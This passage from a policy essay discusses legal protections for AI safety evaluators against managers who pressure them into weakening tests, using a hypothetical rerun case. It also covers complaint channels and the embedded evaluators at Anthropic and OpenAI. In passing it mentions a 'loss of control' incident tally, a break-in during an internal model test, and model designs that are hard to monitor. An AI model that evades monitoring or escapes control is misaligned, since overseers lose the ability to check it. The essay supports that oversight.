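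| Staff | Basis of their independence | Who can overrule a finding | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian military police | Public office | A police superior can end a case, but cannot order an investigator to believe there are grounds for a charge | Parliament |
| Aircraft certification staff | Authority that the FAA delegates | Company executives cannot, but the FAA can take the work back | Congress and the FAA |
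| Nuclear quality inspectors | Federal rules that bind plant operators | Senior executives, who risk enforcement by the NRC | Congress and the NRC |
| AI safety staff | Employment contract and company policy | Company executives | Mostly the company |

California's SB 53 gives company policy some legal force, but it lets a developer rewrite the framework that binds it.

A ban on managers dictating an evaluator's findings would still work at an AI developer, even if the evaluator held no office, because it restrains the managers. EU law already imposes such a ban for data protection officers, who are often ordinary employees. The nuclear rule on independence from cost and schedule would work too, since it governs how a company arranges its reporting lines. Lawmakers could also borrow Canada's requirement that certain instructions about a particular investigation be in writing, which would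 take a manager little effort and leave a record for an examiner.

Canada's leniency towards supervisors would not transfer well to AI developers, because it rests on the supervisors' legal authority to direct police cases. At an AI developer, the product vice-president may have authority over the evaluator only under the company's own organisation chart. If that authority excused interference, the company could make almost any manager immune by placing the safety team under them. Legislators would have to define who counts as a safety supervisor, rather than leave it to the company, and exclude anyone responsible for a product or its launch date.

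A certification inspector can block an aircraft by refusing to sign, but that power would not carry over to AI models unless lawmakers required a signature before a developer could release one. The body receiving complaints also could not rely on recommendations alone. Canada's Provost Marshal, a public official, has declined to respond to some recommendations, and a private company would have even less reason to respond.

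### Protected work and the meaning of interference

A law could protect particular teams or particular kinds of work. Teams are easier to identify, but a developer could avoid the law by moving the work to another team, and OpenAI has already spread its preparedness work over several teams. Protecting the work itself would be safer. The law would then cover anyone who tests a model before release, rates a risk, monitors a model's behaviour or investigates an incident, for as long as they do that work.

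Legislators could limit protection to work that contributes to a risk assessment or incident report that the developer must produce by law or has promised in its framework. This would cover the test in the rerun case but not Mikita Balesni's campaign against model designs that are hard to monitor, because managers are entitled to decide what to build. The law should also cover models that a company uses only internally, since the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test.

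The American rule on pressuring auditors is the best starting point for defining interference, because it does not require proof of motive. A version for AI might define interference as directing, pressuring or obstructing protected work when the person knows, or should know, that this could make the resulting assessment materially misleading. The person would break the rule even if the evaluator resisted.

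The vice-president in the rerun test meets this definition because he told the team to weaken the test and report only the lower score. The definition would apply whether or not he did so to meet the launch date. It could also apply if both scores were below the company's threshold, since readers may rely on the difference between 18 and 6 per cent.

A manager could still stop a worrying test and openly report that it was incomplete. Legislators could require a written reason whenever someone outside the safety team stops a test that has begun to produce results. They could also copy the ban on conflicting duties that protects aircraft certification staff.

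### Who should be able to complain

If only the affected team could complain, the recipient would hear from people who understand the test, but it would receive few complaints, as Canada does under section 250.19. In the rerun case, only the evaluator and her lead could complain, and the lead would have to admit that she helped hide the score. Team members are less likely to complain the harder a manager presses them, so this option would work worst in the most serious cases.

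Legislators could instead give standing to any employee or contractor with direct knowledge of the interference. Hearing the order or seeing the altered record would count as direct knowledge, but hearing a rumour would not. The engineer and the contractor could then complain. They have less to fear from the vice-president and no misconduct of their own to explain.

Letting more people file complaints would bring more mistaken ones, for instance from an engineer who misreads a routine rerun of an evaluation. It could also harm the evaluator whose work is at issue, because a vice-president might wrongly suspect her of complaining. The law would therefore have to forbid retaliation against anyone the employer believes has complained, whether or not they did.

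An organisation could complain on behalf of staff without naming them. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, or the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff might do this. The organisation could also combine accounts from several companies, much as charities do in police super-complaints in England and Wales. But it would not have seen the events, and it might have political aims. Staff would also have to give it confidential information, a disclosure that SB 53 does not expressly protect. A regulator could reduce this problem by accepting an outline from the organisation and collecting the records directly from the employee.

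For a single altered test, the best of these options is to give standing to anyone with direct knowledge, because the vice-president would then have to worry about people outside the team he controls. The NRC accepts allegations from anyone, so a regulator can handle complaints from a much wider group than this. Giving standing to organisations would be more useful when several teams report similar pressure before launches and no one person can show the pattern.

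### Who should receive complaints

California's Attorney General can already sue AI developers. When Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November 2026, he said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. An office that brings such a case has good reason to listen to insiders. But it chooses which cases to pursue, and it might well pass over a single altered test that had not yet harmed anyone. For the office to handle interference complaints well, the legislature would have to give it technical staff and require it to decide each one.

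A federal body could take complaints from every state, though staff would then depend on whoever controlled it. Wiblin raises a similar problem with a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could request an order to halt a model's training. The request would go to a single court in Washington, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin would let state attorneys general petition the court as well.

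He accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving the administration more discretion, because some officials have been hostile to the company. The same concern applies to complaints, since a hostile official could use a weak complaint as a pretext to punish a developer, and a friendly one could suppress a sound complaint. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be less exposed to both dangers than a department under a cabinet secretary, particularly if staff could also go to a state authority.

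The EU's AI Office is the best equipped of the existing public bodies, at least in theory, because it has a confidential inbox and can demand test records. But it may have no case if an evaluator resists improper pressure, and it cannot reinstate someone fired in San Francisco.

Independent auditors would have the technical knowledge that most public bodies lack. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord promising independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, and auditors have a reason not to offend a developer that chooses and pays them.

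An external evaluator may have business ties to the developer it assesses. Anthropic, for example, will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An employee deciding whether to accuse a vice-president would have to take these ties into account, even though they do not prove that Accenture would be lenient. It would be better for a public body to receive the employee's complaint and hire an auditor without such ties to judge the test.

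### Embedded evaluators as recipients

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using them on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and that its evaluators would have "employee-like access".

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them. Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess.

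Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers the company is setting up. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, examine narrow questions and need approval to publish.

OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. thezvi reports that METR will set its own priorities within one large training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which makes Goodfire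 an awkward recipient for complaints about OpenAI's managers.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. Transluce accepts no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

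Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Whether staff can take a complaint to these evaluators depends on the company. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If the rerun test happened there, the employee who ran it could probably show METR both scores, and METR could publish a finding about the company's practices. But METR has no power to order a correction or protect her job, and Anthropic could withdraw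 the invitation.

An engineer at OpenAI could hardly complain to Apollo in confidence, because Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff it has not approved. Transluce has better access to the board than OpenAI's policy gives the company's own staff. It can take disputes over access and redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its complete findings.

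Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or end their mandate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

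Embedded evaluators are better placed to find evidence than to decide complaints. A law could protect employees who approach them in confidence and require the evaluators to pass any interference complaint to a regulator. Developers would then have to drop any rule that the company must hear of such conversations first.

### What the recipient could demand, order and publish

In the rerun case, the recipient would need the settings and results of both runs, the vice-president's messages to the lead, and the drafts of the risk report. It should be able to order the company to preserve these records as soon as the complaint arrives. It should also be able to demand them without first calling a public hearing, a power Canada's commission lacks. Developers would also have to keep work discussions about test results on systems that save them. Otherwise a manager could order the interference in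 a disappearing message.

The recipient would need enough people to read what it collects. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly less reliable than human researchers. A complaint about one test would involve far fewer records, but a recipient with two or three technical staff could still fall behind.

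The system would also have to work quickly. The vice-president gave his order three weeks before launch, whereas the NRC took more than five years to settle the penalty for the Watts Bar restart. The recipient of a complaint could split its inquiry into two stages. In the first, it might have two weeks to decide whether the published result was misleading, which it should be able to tell from the test logs, and to order a correction. In the second, it could take longer to establish who gave the order and whether to penalise anyone. Apollo Research has proposed that embedded evaluators check particular safety claims that a developer makes, which resembles the first stage.

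The recipient of a complaint could have the power to correct a risk report without the power to stop a release or make other decisions about the product. Once the report showed 31 per cent, the developer's own framework would require extra safeguards, and California's Attorney General could sue if the company ignored that requirement.

An external complaint system should publish its findings together with the company's reply, leaving out dangerous or confidential details. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the complaint system should not accept that restriction. A regulator could keep such a model's scores secret and still announce that a manager had interfered with the model's testing.

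The recipient would also need the lead's evidence. A complaint system could offer her the leniency that SB 53 and the EU's Whistleblower Directive lack, by protecting her from discipline if she came forward promptly and told the truth. That would give the vice-president's subordinates a reason to report him before anyone discovered what they had done.

### Four objections

Managers need to be free to direct research, and safety staff are sometimes wrong. A manager who fears a complaint may leave a flawed test uncorrected. The definition above protects him if he corrects the test, records his reason and keeps the original result. It also leaves him free to cancel projects, move staff and choose between model designs. He might still have to answer an unfounded complaint. Developers would probably have to accept some fruitless inquiries, like those into Canada's police supervisors, to expose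 the occasional real case.

Complaints could also reveal trade secrets or dangerous information. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees, and that public disclosure might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Both dangers are much smaller if staff complain in confidence to a public body. In the rerun case, that body would need test settings and scores, not the model's weights. The institute adds that companies might worry less if the law protected only the official channel, but staff would then have no protected alternative if the official recipient ignored them.

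An examiner would need confidential information to judge some complaints. Tomek Korbak and Balesni, for example, were worried about model designs that OpenAI wanted to hide, and an examiner could not have judged a complaint about the monitoring of such a model without learning something about its design. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests a partial answer. Anthropic generally withholds model architectures but tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A public examiner should not need the company's approval, but could agree to read the most sensitive files on the company's premises.

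Staff might also flood the system with complaints or misuse it. Few Canadian military police complain of interference, which suggests that the system could instead be underused, but AI staff may behave differently. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow down AI development in the summer of 2026, and some might use complaints to delay a launch they oppose, so filing a complaint should not automatically stop a release. The recipient could also dismiss complaints that show no direct knowledge, and penalise people who knowingly lie, as EU law does.

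The hardest objection to answer is that safety teams are so small that complainants are easy to identify. If only three people know about a test, a vice-president can guess who complained as soon as the regulator asks for the test's records. A regulator could make this harder by routinely collecting the records of every major test before a launch, so that a request would not reveal that anyone had complained. Embedded evaluators with regular access to those records might notice a missing test run without help from staff. A legal duty to report interference would at least let an evaluator say that she had no choice. Canada's Bill C-11 will introduce such a duty for military police in certain circumstances.

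None of this would conceal the team lead's identity, so she would have to rely on the law against retaliation and on leniency for her part in the rerun. If executives can see her messages and set her pay, she would also need that protection to begin when she first asks the regulator for advice, before she decides whether to complain.
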